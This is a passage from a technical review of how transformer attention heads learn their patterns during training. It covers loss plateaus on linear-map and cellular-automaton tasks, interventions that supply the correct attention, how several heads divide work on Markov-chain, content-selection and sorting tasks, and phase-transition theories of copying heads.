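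An unsolved bit has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Because the loss is averaged over the 32 tokens of a sequence, learning one row lowers it by only about 0.02 nats. Learning all 16 rows lowers the loss in steps from 0.67 to 0.32 nats. The remaining loss comes from the random input bits, which no model can predict.

In one jump, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, the entropy of two of the eight heads dropped together as the loss on one output bit fell to zero. At step 2,500, both heads spread their attention roughly evenly for that output bit. By step 3,000, their combined attention was concentrated on the positions in the corresponding row of A.

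Baherwani and colleagues sum the attention entropy over the 16 output positions, using batch-averaged weights, so learning one row changes only one of the 16 terms. If a single head spreads its attention evenly over all three relevant bits, that term falls from at most 2.77 nats to 1.10. A head that had learned all 16 rows this way would still have a sum of 17.6 nats, about 40% of the maximum, so a search for near one-hot heads would miss it.

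When s = S, the ideal pattern is even attention to every input bit. Heads start close to this pattern, so success requires hardly any fall in entropy. Models learned this case even with 32 bits.

The entropy formula includes only the weights on the input bits and does not rescale them to sum to one. Entropy would therefore also fall if a head moved its weight from the input bits to the output bits already written, even if it had not found the relevant input bits. An entropy curve alone could not rule this out, but the attention maps do for the two heads in the highlighted jump.

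### What makes a pattern hard to find

Whether a model learned the linear map within 10,000 steps depended on both S and s. The number of possible rows is the number of ways to choose s positions from S.

| Input bits S | Relevant bits s | Possible rows | Result within 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 to 8 | 70 at most | Learned for every s |
| 16 | 3 | 560 | Learned, in jumps |
| 16 | 8 | 12,870 | Almost no progress |
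| 32 | 1 | 32 | Learned |
| 32 | 16 | about 601 million | Not learned |
| 32 | 32 | 1 | Learned |

*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a companion article to the paper, points out that the number of possible rows peaks at s = S/2, where learning was also hardest, and suggests that training resembles a search through possible attention patterns.

The number of possible rows cannot be the whole explanation. There are 496 for S = 32 and s = 2, fewer than the 560 for S = 16 and s = 3, yet Baherwani and colleagues report that models given 32 bits almost always failed except at s = 1 and s = S. Input length itself seems to matter, perhaps because each relevant bit starts with a smaller share of the attention when the input is longer.

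The search is also unlikely to be blind. Barak and colleagues trained several kinds of network, mostly without attention, to compute the parity of a few bits out of many. A blind search would sometimes succeed early by luck, but they saw no early successes in a million trials. Training time depended heavily on the initial weights and much less on the random choice of training data. Their analysis shows that gradient descent steadily strengthens the correct solution while the loss barely moves.

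On both tasks, adding heads of a given size lowered the final loss. Baherwani and colleagues also fixed the total width at 128 and varied how many heads shared it. On the linear map, even 128 heads of dimension 1 learned quickly. This is surprising because such a head computes each logit as the product of two numbers, so all its queries rank the visible positions in the same order or exactly the reverse. Each head can therefore pick out very few different positions, although 128 of them together offer many choices. On the cellular automaton, the same split slowed learning and slightly raised the final loss, which Baherwani and colleagues attribute to the heads being too small to hold information about the rule.

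One layer was enough to solve the linear map, but models with 8 or 12 layers failed to solve it in 10,000 steps. On the automaton with many tables, one layer was too few, and adding more helped steadily.

The automaton task was hard to learn mainly because of its length. Baherwani and colleagues trained four-layer models with C = 4 colours, T = 16 states and N = 256 tables. As the number of cells per state, S, grew from 4 to 256, the loss curves changed from smooth to abrupt, and with 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 steps. The relevant window still had three cells, but a full sequence had 8,192 tokens, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give the window less than 0.04% of it near the end of the sequence. Changing the number of tables or colours mostly left the length of the plateau unchanged, except where the task became too hard to learn. However, the number of tokens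 per batch stayed fixed, so larger states also meant fewer sequences in each batch.

When sequences had very few states, adding more shortened the plateau because it gave the model more evidence about the active table. Beyond some point, the added length outweighed this benefit, and adding states slowed learning.

A comparison with other architectures suggests that part of the difficulty comes from how transformers compute attention. MLP-Mixer mixes information between positions using learned weights that do not depend on content, instead of comparing queries with keys. It learned the linear map about ten times faster than the transformer. When the state size rose from 16 to 32 bits, it was the only one of seven architectures to make any progress.

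On the cellular automaton, however, MLP-Mixer did worse than the transformer. Baherwani and colleagues think this is because MLP-Mixer must learn the three-cell window separately at every position, whereas a query-key circuit can represent the same offset for all positions at once. The companion article instead attributes the gap to the need to use context. Training both architectures on a single table, where there is no rule to infer, would help distinguish the two explanations.

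### Giving the model the correct pattern

Baherwani and colleagues took their main causal test from *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025). Gopalani, Lubana and Hu had earlier trained a model to fill in missing entries of a matrix (*Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, 2024). Its attention heads took on interpretable patterns when the loss suddenly dropped. That timing did not show whether slow attention learning causes the plateau, so Gopalani and Hu intervened on the attention during training.

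The main task is a moving-window sum. The model reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16, then writes 16 outputs. The first output copies the first number, and every later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs modulo 17. For example, if the inputs start with 5, 9 and 14, the outputs start with 5, 14 and 6. The ideal attention pattern therefore has one relevant position for the first output and two for each of the others. Each training step used new sequences, so memorisation cannot explain the results.

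The model had one layer and one head of linear attention, which uses the products of queries and keys as weights without applying a softmax. These weights can be negative, so they have no Shannon entropy. Gopalani and Hu instead measured the share of the total absolute weight on the relevant positions. This share rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, and much of the rise came between steps 50 and 150, while the loss was still almost flat. A softmax version had an even longer plateau in the loss, so softmax can lengthen the plateau but is not necessary for it.

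Gopalani and Hu's measure rose gradually, while the entropy in the linear-map experiment dropped suddenly. The different models and tasks may explain some of this, but entropy also changes little when a head first starts to favour the relevant positions. For example, a head that spreads its weight evenly within the relevant and irrelevant groups might raise its total weight on three relevant positions out of 16 from 0.19 to 0.30. The relevant share would grow by 60%, but the entropy would fall by only 0.04 nats, or about 1%. A flat entropy curve therefore does not rule out progress in finding the right positions.

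During the plateau, the model could already copy the first number, but its other outputs tended to repeat the same token. After the attention layer, its internal vectors at different output positions had become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, while the vectors entering that layer remained distinct.

The intervention multiplied the attention weights at the relevant positions by a constant c, leaving out the first output. With c = 10 from the start, the model converged faster and the similarity peaked at about 0.6. With c = 0.2 or 0.5, the plateau lasted much longer. Because linear attention does not rescale its weights to a fixed sum, c also changes the size of the signal that passes through the head, which could speed up or slow down learning.

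A second experiment avoids that problem. Gopalani and Hu trained a model to completion, kept its embeddings and its query and key matrices, and retrained the later layers from scratch. The plateau almost disappeared. It remained when they instead kept only the trained MLP, or only the embeddings and the output layer. This difference is the best evidence that attention was the slow part, because it shows that keeping just any trained component does not remove the plateau.

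They also found abrupt learning in tasks such as multi-digit addition and running sums. Copying or reversing the whole input produced only a very brief plateau. Each output in these two tasks depends on just one input position, so near one-hot patterns were among the easiest to learn, as they were at s = 1 in the linear map.

The running-sum task shows that a task can have more than one set of relevant positions. The tenth output is defined as the sum of the first ten inputs, but the trained model attended instead to the tenth input and the ninth output, which is the sum of the first nine inputs.

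Baherwani and colleagues adapted the intervention to softmax attention. They added c to the logits of the relevant positions in every head, which multiplies those positions' weights by exp(c) before rescaling. For example, if a head attends evenly to 16 bits, three of them relevant, c = 5 would raise the total weight on the relevant bits from 0.19 to 0.97 and lower the head's entropy from 2.77 to 1.27 nats. Because the bias itself lowers entropy, low entropy is not evidence of learning here, and the measure to use is how quickly the loss falls.

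Models now learned the linear map with S = 16 and s = 8 in fewer than 1,000 steps, whereas before they had made almost no progress in 10,000. On the cellular automaton, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps for every state size, and models could now learn the 512-cell case, which they could not before.

The linear-map result is less informative than it looks. Linear maps differ only in the matrix A, so the bias reveals nearly the whole solution and the model only has to learn parity. The automaton is a better test because the bias indicates the three-cell window but none of the 256 tables. However, Baherwani and colleagues defined the end of the plateau as a loss below 1.3, which is not far below the 1.39 nats of random guessing among four colours. Their measure therefore shows that the correct window lets learning start, but not how quickly the model masters the rules.

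### Patterns that depend on content

Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks use positional patterns and that heads that attend by content, such as induction heads, may behave differently. The bias would have to change with every sequence to produce a content-based pattern.

Some of the same symptoms appeared when Gopalani and Hu trained a two-layer model on sequences that contain 16 tokens and then a random order in which to repeat them, so that the position to attend to depends on the sequence's contents. The model first learned to output the right tokens in the wrong order, and only later to put them in the given order.

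In Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), *The emergence of sparse attention*, small transformers read pairs of tokens and then had to recall the partner of a given token. This requires an induction circuit with two sparse attention patterns, which the models learned together in a single sudden transition. The plateau before the transition grew roughly with the 2.25th power of the number of pairs, so doubling the pairs made it nearly five times as long. Sequence length is therefore an obstacle to learning content-dependent patterns too, but the experiment did not supply the model with the correct attention, so it cannot show that attention alone was the bottleneck.

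Cellular automata with unseen rules separate the positional part of the problem from the content-dependent part. In *Spatial Induction Heads*, Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to continue an automaton whose rule table was not in the training data. The first layer gathers the relevant cells, and the second finds earlier cells with the same neighbourhood and uses what followed them. For a one-dimensional automaton, the first layer needs four adjacent cells, because the three that determine the next cell and the three that determined the current cell overlap in two.

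The models gathered information from the four cells either with one head spread over all of them or with a separate head for each. Both versions predicted at least 99.99% of cells correctly on unseen deterministic rules. The ideal entropy is about 1.39 nats for an evenly spread shared head and zero for each separate head. Blocking attention to the relevant cells in either layer reduced accuracy, while blocking the same number of random cells had little effect.

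For the second layer, sharp attention can hurt prediction. When the rule is random, the best prediction comes from counting how often each outcome followed the current neighbourhood, so the head should spread its weight evenly over all the matches. With ten matches, its ideal entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. A one-hot head would base its prediction on a single past outcome. When the rule is deterministic, every match has the same outcome, so attending to one match gives the same prediction as attending to all of them.

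In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) tested a two-layer transformer with two-dimensional automata on an 8 × 8 grid. They counted a continuation as correct only if all 512 predicted cells were right. On unseen rules, the transformer got 25.8% of continuations right. It got 99.9% right when they attached to each token the 3 × 3 block of cells around it in the previous frame, so that the model no longer had to gather those cells itself. The model still had to match situations by content, and it learned to do so once it had the neighbouring cells. However, the added information also paired each situation with its outcome, so the improvement does not come purely from knowing where the neighbours are.

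Another of their models had to learn the pairing itself. One of its attention layers reliably found the same cell in the previous frame, but its attention remained spread out when it retrieved matching situations. The model completed 88.8% of the continuations. Most errors involved situations it had seen only once or twice, where many near matches together outweighed the exact one. Sharper attention to the exact match should have helped here, but fixing the sharpness of the softmax in advance did not solve the problem.

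Learning where to attend may also depend on what the rest of the model is learning. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) includes a formal-language task in which the model must attend to two target symbols. When all the weights were trained together, a different head learned to attend to each symbol. When the attention weights were trained in a separate phase, one head still learned its symbol nearly as well, but in many runs the other symbol received little more attention than irrelevant ones. Supplying a finished attention pattern cannot reveal this kind of dependence, because the model never has to learn the pattern.

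## Controlled training: how several heads divide the work

A finished attention map can show that two heads attend to different symbols, but not whether they differed from the start or first learned the same pattern and separated later. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, followed several heads through training on a Markov chain and found that all of them learn the most important pattern first, then leave it one at a time.

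### A Markov chain with three groups of positions

In the main experiment, the chain has 50 possible symbols, and each new symbol depends on the previous 12. Yüksel and colleagues divide these 12 positions into three groups, counting back from the symbol to predict: I(1) holds positions 1 to 4, I(2) holds 5 to 8 and I(3) holds 9 to 12. They draw the next symbol from

xₜ ~ softmax( Σₖ Aₖ Σ_{i∈I(k)} αᵢ xₜ₋ᵢ )

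Each symbol x is a one-hot vector with 50 entries. The weights αᵢ within a group sum to one, and here each is 1/4, so the inner sum gives the share of each symbol in the group. For example, if the last four symbols are 7, 7, 12 and 30, the inner sum for the first group has 1/2 at entry 7 and 1/4 at each of entries 12 and 30. The matrix Aₖ turns these shares into scores for the next symbol. The outer sum adds the scores from the three groups, and the softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

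The scale of each matrix sets the importance of its group. Yüksel and colleagues multiply three random orthogonal matrices by 28.9, 17 and 10, so the four most recent symbols have the most influence on the next one. Each sequence starts with 12 random symbols, followed by 20 that the chain generates.

One attention layer with three heads can represent this rule. Each head spreads its weight evenly over one group, and its output-value circuit applies that group's matrix. The ideal pattern is sparse but not one-hot, with an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A head that sharpened further would lose information by underweighting some of the four symbols that the rule averages. For a group with a single position, the ideal pattern would be one-hot.

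### From one shared pattern to three

Yüksel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with three heads and plotted the attention patterns at four points in training:

- At step 0, all three heads attended evenly to the visible tokens.
- By step 60, all three focused on the first group, with a little weight left on the second.
- By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, while the other two stayed on the first.
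- By step 1,000, each head attended to a different group.

The most recent symbol received less weight than the rest of its group. It is at the current position, so the residual stream carries it to the output without attention.

To check what the model could predict at each stage, Yüksel and colleagues trained other transformers that saw only the last 4, 8 or 12 symbols. The full model's predictions first came close to those of the 4-symbol model, then the 8-symbol model and finally the 12-symbol model. They conclude that the model learns each attention pattern together with the matrix that uses it.

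Most of this development would not show up in the entropy of single heads. The table below gives the entropies for idealised versions of the four patterns, at a position that can attend to 30 tokens. "Mean per head" is the average of the three heads' entropies. "Heads averaged first" is the entropy after averaging the three heads' weights into one set.

| Step | Idealised pattern | Mean per head (nats) | Heads averaged first (nats) | Difference (nats) |
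|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All heads even over 30 tokens | 3.40 | 3.40 | 0 |
| 60 | All heads on group 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 300 | Two heads on group 1, one on group 2 | 1.39 | 2.02 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | One head on each group | 1.39 | 2.48 | 1.10 |

The mean entropy falls only when the heads learn the first group. It then stays at 1.39 nats while the model learns the other two groups, because each head moves its attention from one set of four positions to another.

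### Two entropies that separate redundant heads from different ones

The difference between the two entropies in the table is the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the heads' attention weights, which measures how much the heads' patterns differ. It equals the mutual information between a randomly chosen head and the position it attends to. It is zero if all heads have the same weights and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of heads, if no two heads attend to the same position. When heads are sharp, their mean entropy is low, and the entropy of their averaged weights is also low if they attend to the same position but higher if they attend to different ones.

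Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, applied this test to image models with 16 heads in the last layer. They compared a standard training method, DINOv2, with a version that adds two loss terms. One term rewards the model for matching the output of heads that focus on a region of the image with the representation of that region cropped out. The other does the same for everything outside a masked region. Both entropies are on a scale where even attention scores 1:

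| Training | Mean per head | Heads averaged first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.884 | 0.927 | 0.042 |
| DINOv2 with the added losses | 0.749 | 0.917 | 0.167 |

With the added losses, individual heads became more focused, but together they still covered nearly as much of the image. If the scale refers to the 196 patches into which the model divides an image, the typical head went from about 106 effective patches to 52, while the attention averaged over all heads went only from 133 to 126. The heads are still far from one-hot, but they differ from one another much more than before.

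The added losses directly reward this kind of division, so the study does not show that heads divide an image this way on their own. With this division, a standard score for separating objects from their background rose from 63.7% to 67.3% on one dataset, but accuracy at classifying images by their nearest neighbours fell from 81.7% to 80.3%.

In the Markov task, where heads attend at fixed distances, both entropies should be computed from the weights at one position of one input, before any averaging over positions and inputs. The test also measures only where heads attend, so a head that puts its weight on an attention sink raises the difference between the entropies just as much as one that has found a relevant group.

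### What the stages depend on

Yüksel and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stripped-down model that has no MLP, normalisation or residual connections. It reads six past symbols in three groups of two. The same stages appeared, so they could use this simpler model to vary one factor at a time.

They first varied the size of the random numbers that set the heads' initial attention. Smaller numbers slowed learning. When all the numbers were zero, the model learned only the first pattern. Identical heads receive identical updates, so they stay identical, and three identical heads can do no more than one head with a larger output. The heads must therefore start with random differences to divide the work, though these differences have little effect on which pattern is learned first.

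The relative importance of the groups determined how clearly the stages separated. When each matrix was 1.5 times as large as the next, the model went through three distinct stages. At a ratio of 1.3, the stages overlapped. When all three matrices were the same size, the model first learned one pattern, which varied by chance, and then learned the other two at the same time. The loss can therefore drop fewer times than the number of patterns learned.

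The model went through fewer stages when it was trained on 600 sequences instead of the usual 9,000. It concentrated its attention on the first two groups and gave the third very little weight, even after it had started to fit noise in the training data. The stages also appeared when every training step used new sequences, so they are not a product of limited data.

Several other variations left the main result intact:

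- When the most distant group was the most important, the heads learned that group first. Importance rather than closeness therefore sets the order, and the stages were generally easier to see in this arrangement.
- Plain stochastic gradient descent gave the same qualitative behaviour as AdamW, the usual optimiser, and removing weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) made almost no difference.
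- With two positions per group weighted 0.7 and 0.3, heads gave more attention to the position with the larger weight.
- In models with two layers, the first stage was less pronounced.

The optimiser results make it unlikely that AdamW or weight decay creates the sharp attention patterns. The unequal weights show that the heads follow the proportions in the rule instead of becoming as sharp as possible.

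Matching heads to groups is harder when the groups overlap. In one variation, the groups covered positions 5 to 8, 3 to 6 and 1 to 4, so several combinations of attention patterns and matrices could give the same predictions. A head that doesn't match any of the groups may therefore still be part of a correct solution. Models with three and four heads learned the patterns in different orders. Even the main task has more than one exact decomposition, although training consistently found the one with a separate head for each group.

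### Why heads leave one at a time

To explain the stages, Yüksel and colleagues analysed a simpler regression task. The model receives T random vectors, h of which are relevant. The target is the sum of the relevant vectors, each multiplied by its own matrix Aₖ, plus noise. Each head k has a single set of attention weights sₖⱼ over the positions j and one value matrix Vₖ. The ideal pattern for each head in this task is one-hot.

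At position j, the model effectively applies the matrix Σₖ sₖⱼ Vₖ. Let Rⱼ be the error in that matrix, meaning the one that the rule applies at position j minus the one that the model applies. Apart from the noise, the loss is half the sum of all squared entries of these errors. If training takes very small steps, the value matrices and attention logits qₖⱼ change at the rates

dVₖ/dt = Σⱼ sₖⱼ Rⱼ

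dqₖⱼ/dt = sₖⱼ (gₖⱼ − Σₘ sₖₘ gₖₘ), where gₖⱼ = ⟨Vₖ, Rⱼ⟩

The product ⟨Vₖ, Rⱼ⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices. It is large when the head's value matrix is already close to what the model lacks at position j. The second equation therefore raises the logit of a position where more attention would reduce the error by more than average. The stages follow from these two equations.

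1. The value matrices start at zero, so every g is zero and the attention cannot move. The values change first, and each Vₖ becomes a small mixture of all the relevant matrices.
2. The gain gₖⱼ at each relevant position is then proportional to the squared size mⱼ² of its matrix. Attention grows fastest at the most important position, and it does so in every head.
3. While the heads are nearly identical, they act as one head, which applies the same matrix to everything it attends to. With attention weights s and the best possible value matrix, such a head removes an amount of squared error equal to Σⱼ mⱼ²sⱼ² / Σⱼ sⱼ². This is a weighted average of the squared sizes, so it is largest when all the attention is on the most important position. With sizes 2.89, 1.7 and 1, a one-hot pattern removes 8.35, whereas an even split over the first two positions removes only 5.62.
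4. All h heads settle on that position, and each supplies 1/h of its matrix. The loss now hardly changes. This is a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes although the loss would fall in some directions.
5. One head still has slightly more attention on the second position than the others do. Its attention logits barely move, because the factor sₖⱼ is tiny everywhere except at the first position. Its value matrix is free to change, however, and begins to pick up part of A₂. This increases the gain at the second position until the head's attention moves there.
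6. The model reaches another saddle point, and a further head leaves for the third position.

In step 5, the departing head still attends mostly to the first position, so it wrongly applies part of A₂ there. The remaining heads cancel the error by adding a negative multiple of A₂ to their own value matrices, and this correction fades as the departing head's attention moves away. Yüksel and colleagues observed these negative components in the stripped-down transformer trained on the Markov task. This observation supports the theory better than the stages alone do, since many theories predict stages. A head's output-value circuit can also be misleading in the middle of a transition, because part of what it writes only corrects another head's error.

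The theory also explains why smaller initial differences slow learning. If the heads start a distance ε apart, they can stay close together for a time that grows with log(1/ε).

The proofs give sufficient conditions for each stage but do not guarantee that it occurs from every starting point. They assume infinitely small steps, unlimited data and relevant matrices that are orthogonal to one another. For the second stage, they also treat the remaining heads as adjusting instantly and assume that the departing head does not return to the first position. In simulations, the simplified equations closely followed the full ones.

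### Heads that select by content

The groups in the Markov task are at fixed distances, but Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, studied a task where the relevant position changes with every sequence. Each of L tokens is a random vector of dimension D. One of them, at a random position, also contains a signal, and the model has to output that token. The signal is a mixture of a few hidden directions, which stay the same throughout training, in proportions that vary between sequences.

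Each head has a single vector kₕ and scores a token by its dot product with kₕ. After the softmax, the model averages the heads' outputs. When D is large, a few quantities describe the whole course of training, mainly how closely each head aligns with each hidden direction.

The heads again start by learning the same thing. In one example, the signal always contains the first direction and a second direction whose sign is random. All the heads quickly align with the first direction, which is the average of the signal. Later they separate, with some aligning with the positive version of the second direction and others with the negative version. With D = 10,000, the heads began aligning with the first direction at about time 1, in the theory's units, and began separating at about time 10.

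The heads take longer to separate because their initial differences are small. A random vector's alignment with a hidden direction is of order 1/√D. The differences between heads grow exponentially, so they take time of order log D to become noticeable, whereas the length of the common phase does not grow with D. If the signal has several directions of different strengths, the heads learn the strongest first. If the signal averages to zero, the heads have no common direction to learn in the first phase.

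Ordinary softmax heads in the single-location model learned combinations of directions, unlike the heads in the Markov task, which each ended with their own group. With two directions, four heads can learn the four combinations of plus and minus signs. Heads can therefore have distinct and stable roles even when no head corresponds to a single part of the rule.

Extra or poorly matched heads also hurt performance. The weights of a softmax head always sum to one, so a head whose vector does not match the current signal still attends to something and adds noise to the average. Sagitova and colleagues therefore tested a variant that normalises the weights across all heads together, so that a head without a match can contribute almost nothing. In this variant, heads tended to learn single directions, and the model's error came close to the theoretical minimum. The model has no trained output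 matrix to filter out noise, which probably makes redundant heads more harmful than in a full transformer.

In this model, a fresh batch arrives at every step, so longer training also means more data. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated the effect of data from that of training time by finding the best solution for a fixed dataset. When the number of sequences per dimension, α = N/D, passes a critical value, the heads abruptly start to align with different hidden directions. If the directions differ in strength, each has its own critical value, and the weakest needs the most data. This agrees with Yüksel and colleagues' finding that smaller datasets produce fewer stages, and suggests that some stages depend on whether there is enough data to detect a direction rather than on how the optimiser works. The calculation relies on an assumption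 from statistical physics that is unproven for this model, but simulations support it.

Catteau and colleagues also found that, with little data and weak regularisation, the heads can differ only because they fit different noise in the training sample. In that case, the heads have not learned separate directions, and the difference between them does not improve predictions on new data. A gap between the two entropies could therefore come from noise, so researchers should also check whether the division helps on unseen sequences.

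### Sorting a list with two heads

In a sorting task, heads divide the work within a known algorithm. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer model without MLPs to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The model reads the list and a separator, then writes the numbers in increasing order. If the list is 8, 3, 5 and the model has just written 3, a head should attend to 5, the smallest number above 3, and copy it. The query-key circuit selects the number by comparing values, and the output-value circuit copies it.

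The model learned to sort within the first hundred steps or so. At that point, its two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later they split the vocabulary so that each head copied separate ranges, and the loss fell further. A one-head model also developed the sorting circuits, so the algorithm does not require heads to divide the work.

When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were closer together, the heads divided the numbers into smaller ranges, and their preference for the nearest larger number became steeper. The product of the average gap and this steepness stayed roughly constant for average gaps from about 2 to 18. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that the preference steepens until the softmax gives nearly all the weight to the correct number, after which further steepening would hardly lower the loss. They did not test this explanation by changing the steepness directly.

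To measure whether the split simplifies the model, they used the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Consider all the parameter settings near a trained model whose loss is at most c above that of the trained model. As c shrinks, the volume V(c) of this region shrinks roughly as

V(c) ∝ c^λ

and the exponent λ is the coefficient. For a model with one parameter w and loss w², the region has a width proportional to c^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is proportional to c^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. Reducing c by a factor of 100 makes the first region 10 times narrower but the second only about 3 times. A low coefficient means that many nearby parameter settings work almost equally well, so the solution needs less precision and counts as simpler.

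The coefficient rose while the model learned to sort, stayed fairly constant while the heads overlapped, and fell as the heads split the vocabulary. It also fell without weight decay, so the simplification does not require explicit pressure towards small weights. The split was less clean in that case and was clearest for numbers below about 20.

A fall in the coefficient is not enough by itself to identify a division of labour between heads. The coefficient also fell slightly in the one-head model, which has no second head to share the work. When Urdshals and Urdshals randomly swapped some neighbouring numbers in the sorted training lists, the two heads took on different roles without any fall in the coefficient. The coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a model in training never quite reaches, so comparisons between stages are more reliable than the values themselves.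 Urdshals and Urdshals tested three random seeds for the main two-head model and did not study the effect of seeds systematically. Other researchers had already applied a version of the coefficient to individual heads in language models.

Training on lists with an average gap of 2.2 instead of 4.7 led the heads to divide the work differently. One head copied a gradually shrinking range of numbers until it switched to copy suppression, where attending to a number lowers that number's score. The other head then copied the full range. The coefficient fell further than it had on the first set of lists, indicating a simpler solution, but the model did much worse on lists with wider gaps. This counts against reading a fall in the coefficient as progress towards a general sorting algorithm.

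The variation in the gaps mattered as well as their average. In one series of experiments on lists of ten numbers with an average gap of about 5, low variation left one head almost switched off, moderate variation led to copy suppression and high variation led to a split vocabulary. Urdshals and Urdshals think that uniform gaps make a second head less useful, so weight decay shrinks it. Their test without weight decay used lists that lead to a split, so it does not show whether copy suppression would also persist without weight decay.

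In copy suppression, attention weights would not show how the two heads divide the work. The heads have similar query-key circuits and attend to much the same numbers, so their attention entropies should be similar even though they have opposite effects on the output. When Urdshals and Urdshals replaced the suppressing head's output with its average, accuracy did not change, but the loss rose slightly and the predictions became less confident. They conclude that the copying head does nearly all the sorting and the suppressing head makes small adjustments to its predictions.

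## Theory: why a copying pattern appears suddenly

A head can switch abruptly from spread-out attention to copying even when no other head contributes. Some theories explain this by comparing fully trained networks that saw different amounts of data, while others follow one network as it trains. The difference matters for entropy curves, which usually plot entropy against training steps.

### A mixture of pooling and copying

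*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple copying task. A one-layer network with one head reads L random tokens from a vocabulary of V symbols. At each position, it must output the previous token, which is the job of the previous-token head in an induction circuit. At the first position, it must output the last token of the sequence.

Every position has the same task, so Lavie and colleagues describe the whole attention pattern with a pooling coefficient u and a copying coefficient s. The previous token gets the weight u/L + s/√L, and every other token gets u/L. The head therefore passes on u times the average of all the tokens, plus s/√L times the previous token.

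Pooling gives the model the frequency of each symbol in the sequence, but not where each symbol belongs. If one symbol fills 9 of 25 positions, the model can predict that symbol with probability 9/25 at every position. Copying gives the correct symbol at each position.

Softmax weights must sum to one, so u = 1 − s/√L and only s is free. Attention is even at s = 0 and one-hot at s = √L. With linear attention, u and s are both free, and the head outputs zero when both are zero.

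### Fit to the data against the prior

Lavie and colleagues calculate which attention pattern is most probable given the training data. They start from a prior, which treats the network's weights as random numbers from normal distributions centred on zero. A pattern is more probable under the prior if many settings of small weights produce it. The posterior combines this with the data:

P(pattern | data) ∝ P(pattern) × P(correct outputs | pattern)

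The last factor averages over the output weights and allows for some noise in the outputs. Its influence grows with the number of training sequences, while the prior stays the same. A copying pattern therefore improves the fit enough to make up for the larger weights it needs only when there are many training sequences.

For softmax attention, the prior's penalty on a pattern is proportional to Δ², where Δ is the gap between the previous token's logit and the others. The improvement in fit at first grows roughly with the square of the attention weight. With 25 tokens, a gap of 1 raises the previous token's weight only from 0.04 to 0.10, and a gap of 2 raises it to 0.24. The penalty on a tiny gap is almost zero, so the best pattern always gives the previous token slightly more weight than the others. A somewhat larger gap adds more to the penalty than it improves the fit, until the weight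 is large enough to improve the predictions substantially. The posterior can therefore have two peaks, one for weak copying and one for stronger copying, with less probable patterns in between.

More data raises the peak for stronger copying. When that peak overtakes the other, the most probable pattern jumps. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition. Lavie and colleagues report the transition near 300 training sequences in their main setting, with L = 25 and V = 5.

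The jump need not lead to a near one-hot pattern. The table below gives the most probable pattern under the paper's formula, with the prior scales for the attention and output weights both set to 1. With these values, the formula reproduces the two thresholds the paper reports for linear attention and places the softmax jump at about 276 sequences.

| Training sequences | Weight on the previous token | Entropy (nats) |
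|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | 3.22 |
| Just below 276 | 0.06 | 3.22 |
| Just above 276 | 0.19 | 3.06 |
| 800 | 0.36 | 2.68 |

The maximum entropy is ln 25, or 3.22 nats. At the jump, the attention weight on the previous token triples, but the entropy falls by only about 5%. The output weights can amplify the slightly higher attention on the previous token, so the loss can drop sharply while attention remains broad. The pattern then sharpens gradually as the dataset grows.

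### Linear attention changes more gradually

With linear attention and very little data, the most probable value of both coefficients is zero. Pooling then appears through a second-order phase transition, in which a coefficient starts to grow continuously from zero at a definite threshold. Near the threshold, the negative logarithm of the posterior looks like

r m²/2 + k m⁴/4

where m is the strength of the pattern and k is positive. While r is positive, the best value of m is zero. More data lowers r, and once r is negative the best strength is √(−r/k), which is small at first. Random variation in m also becomes large near the threshold, which can give advance warning of the change.

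The theory predicts this transition at about 23 sequences. Lavie and colleagues summarise their experiments as showing it at about 100, though they tested few dataset sizes in that range. Copying becomes favourable at about 322 sequences and then replaces pooling in what they call a crossover, a fast but smooth change without a sharp threshold. Even a little pooling favours some copying, so the copying coefficient is already slightly above zero when it starts to grow rapidly.

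The amount of data needed for copying also grows differently with sequence length for the two kinds of attention, roughly as L^1.5 √V with linear attention and as L(ln L)² with softmax. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger difference in a related task, where the relevant token is at a random location. With unlimited data, softmax attention reached the lowest possible error, but linear attention did not.

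*A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (2024) describes an earlier model that also had an attention transition that depended on the amount of data. Attention relied on position when data was scarce and switched to content once the amount of data passed a threshold. The error on new data fell noticeably at the switch.

### Checks against trained networks

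Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks for each of 14 dataset sizes, from 1 to 800 sequences. They first used Adam, a standard optimiser, then sampled from the posterior with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise and weight decay to gradient descent. If it runs for long enough, this method visits each setting of the weights in proportion to its posterior probability.

Both methods gave coefficients close to the predicted ones. With softmax, the pooling and copying patterns together accounted for almost all of the learned attention. With linear attention, the match was less complete for sampled networks during the crossover but stayed above 80% once attention had formed. The boundaries also moved as predicted when Lavie and colleagues changed the sequence length and vocabulary size.

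The sampling runs started from the networks that Adam had trained, so the two checks are not fully independent. For linear attention, Lavie and colleagues also left out Adam runs that got stuck at a higher loss. They selected runs by loss rather than by agreement with the theory, but these results still describe only the successful runs. With softmax, every Adam run reached the best solution.

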